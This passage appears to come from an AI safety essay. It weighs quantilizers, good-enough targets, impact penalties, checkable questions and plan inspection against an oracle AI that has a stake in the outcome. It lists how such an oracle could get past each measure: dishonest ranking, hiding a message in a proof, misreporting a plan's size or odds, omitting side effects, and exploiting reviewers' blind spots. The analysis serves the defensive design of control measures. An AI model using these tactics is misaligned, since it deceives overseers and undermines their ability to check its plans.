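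### Which measures need a disinterested oracle

Narrower questions, good-enough targets, quantilizers and impact penalties all change which plan the oracle recommends, even if it has no stake in the outcome. Inspecting the plan also helps, because an honest plan can still be harmful.

If the oracle has a stake in the result, a quantilizer is the most robust option, provided that experts write the plans and something outside the oracle makes the random choice. The probability of choosing plan *a* is at most D(a)/q, however the plans are ranked. Even if the oracle dishonestly ranked the ruthless plan first out of 1,000, a random choice from the top 10% would select it only 1 time in 100. Asking a question whose answer a program can check is also fairly robust, although an oracle might hide a message in a proof.

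Good-enough targets give an oracle with a stake in the outcome more freedom, because it can choose whichever acceptable plan serves it best, or misreport a plan's size and chance of success. Impact penalties have the same weakness if the oracle estimates the impact. Asking about side effects depends almost completely on the oracle having no such stake, since an oracle that wants its plan adopted has a strong reason to leave out the worst ones.

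Inspection depends on the oracle having no stake in the plan, and more so than the measurements suggest. Ebadian and colleagues describe their test as non-adversarial and their accuracy figures as optimistic. An oracle with a stake in the plan would look for flaws that its reviewers tend to miss. An oracle rewarded for approval, as in MONA, has a similar incentive, so the ministry would do better to keep its final reviewers separate from the people whose ratings train the oracle.
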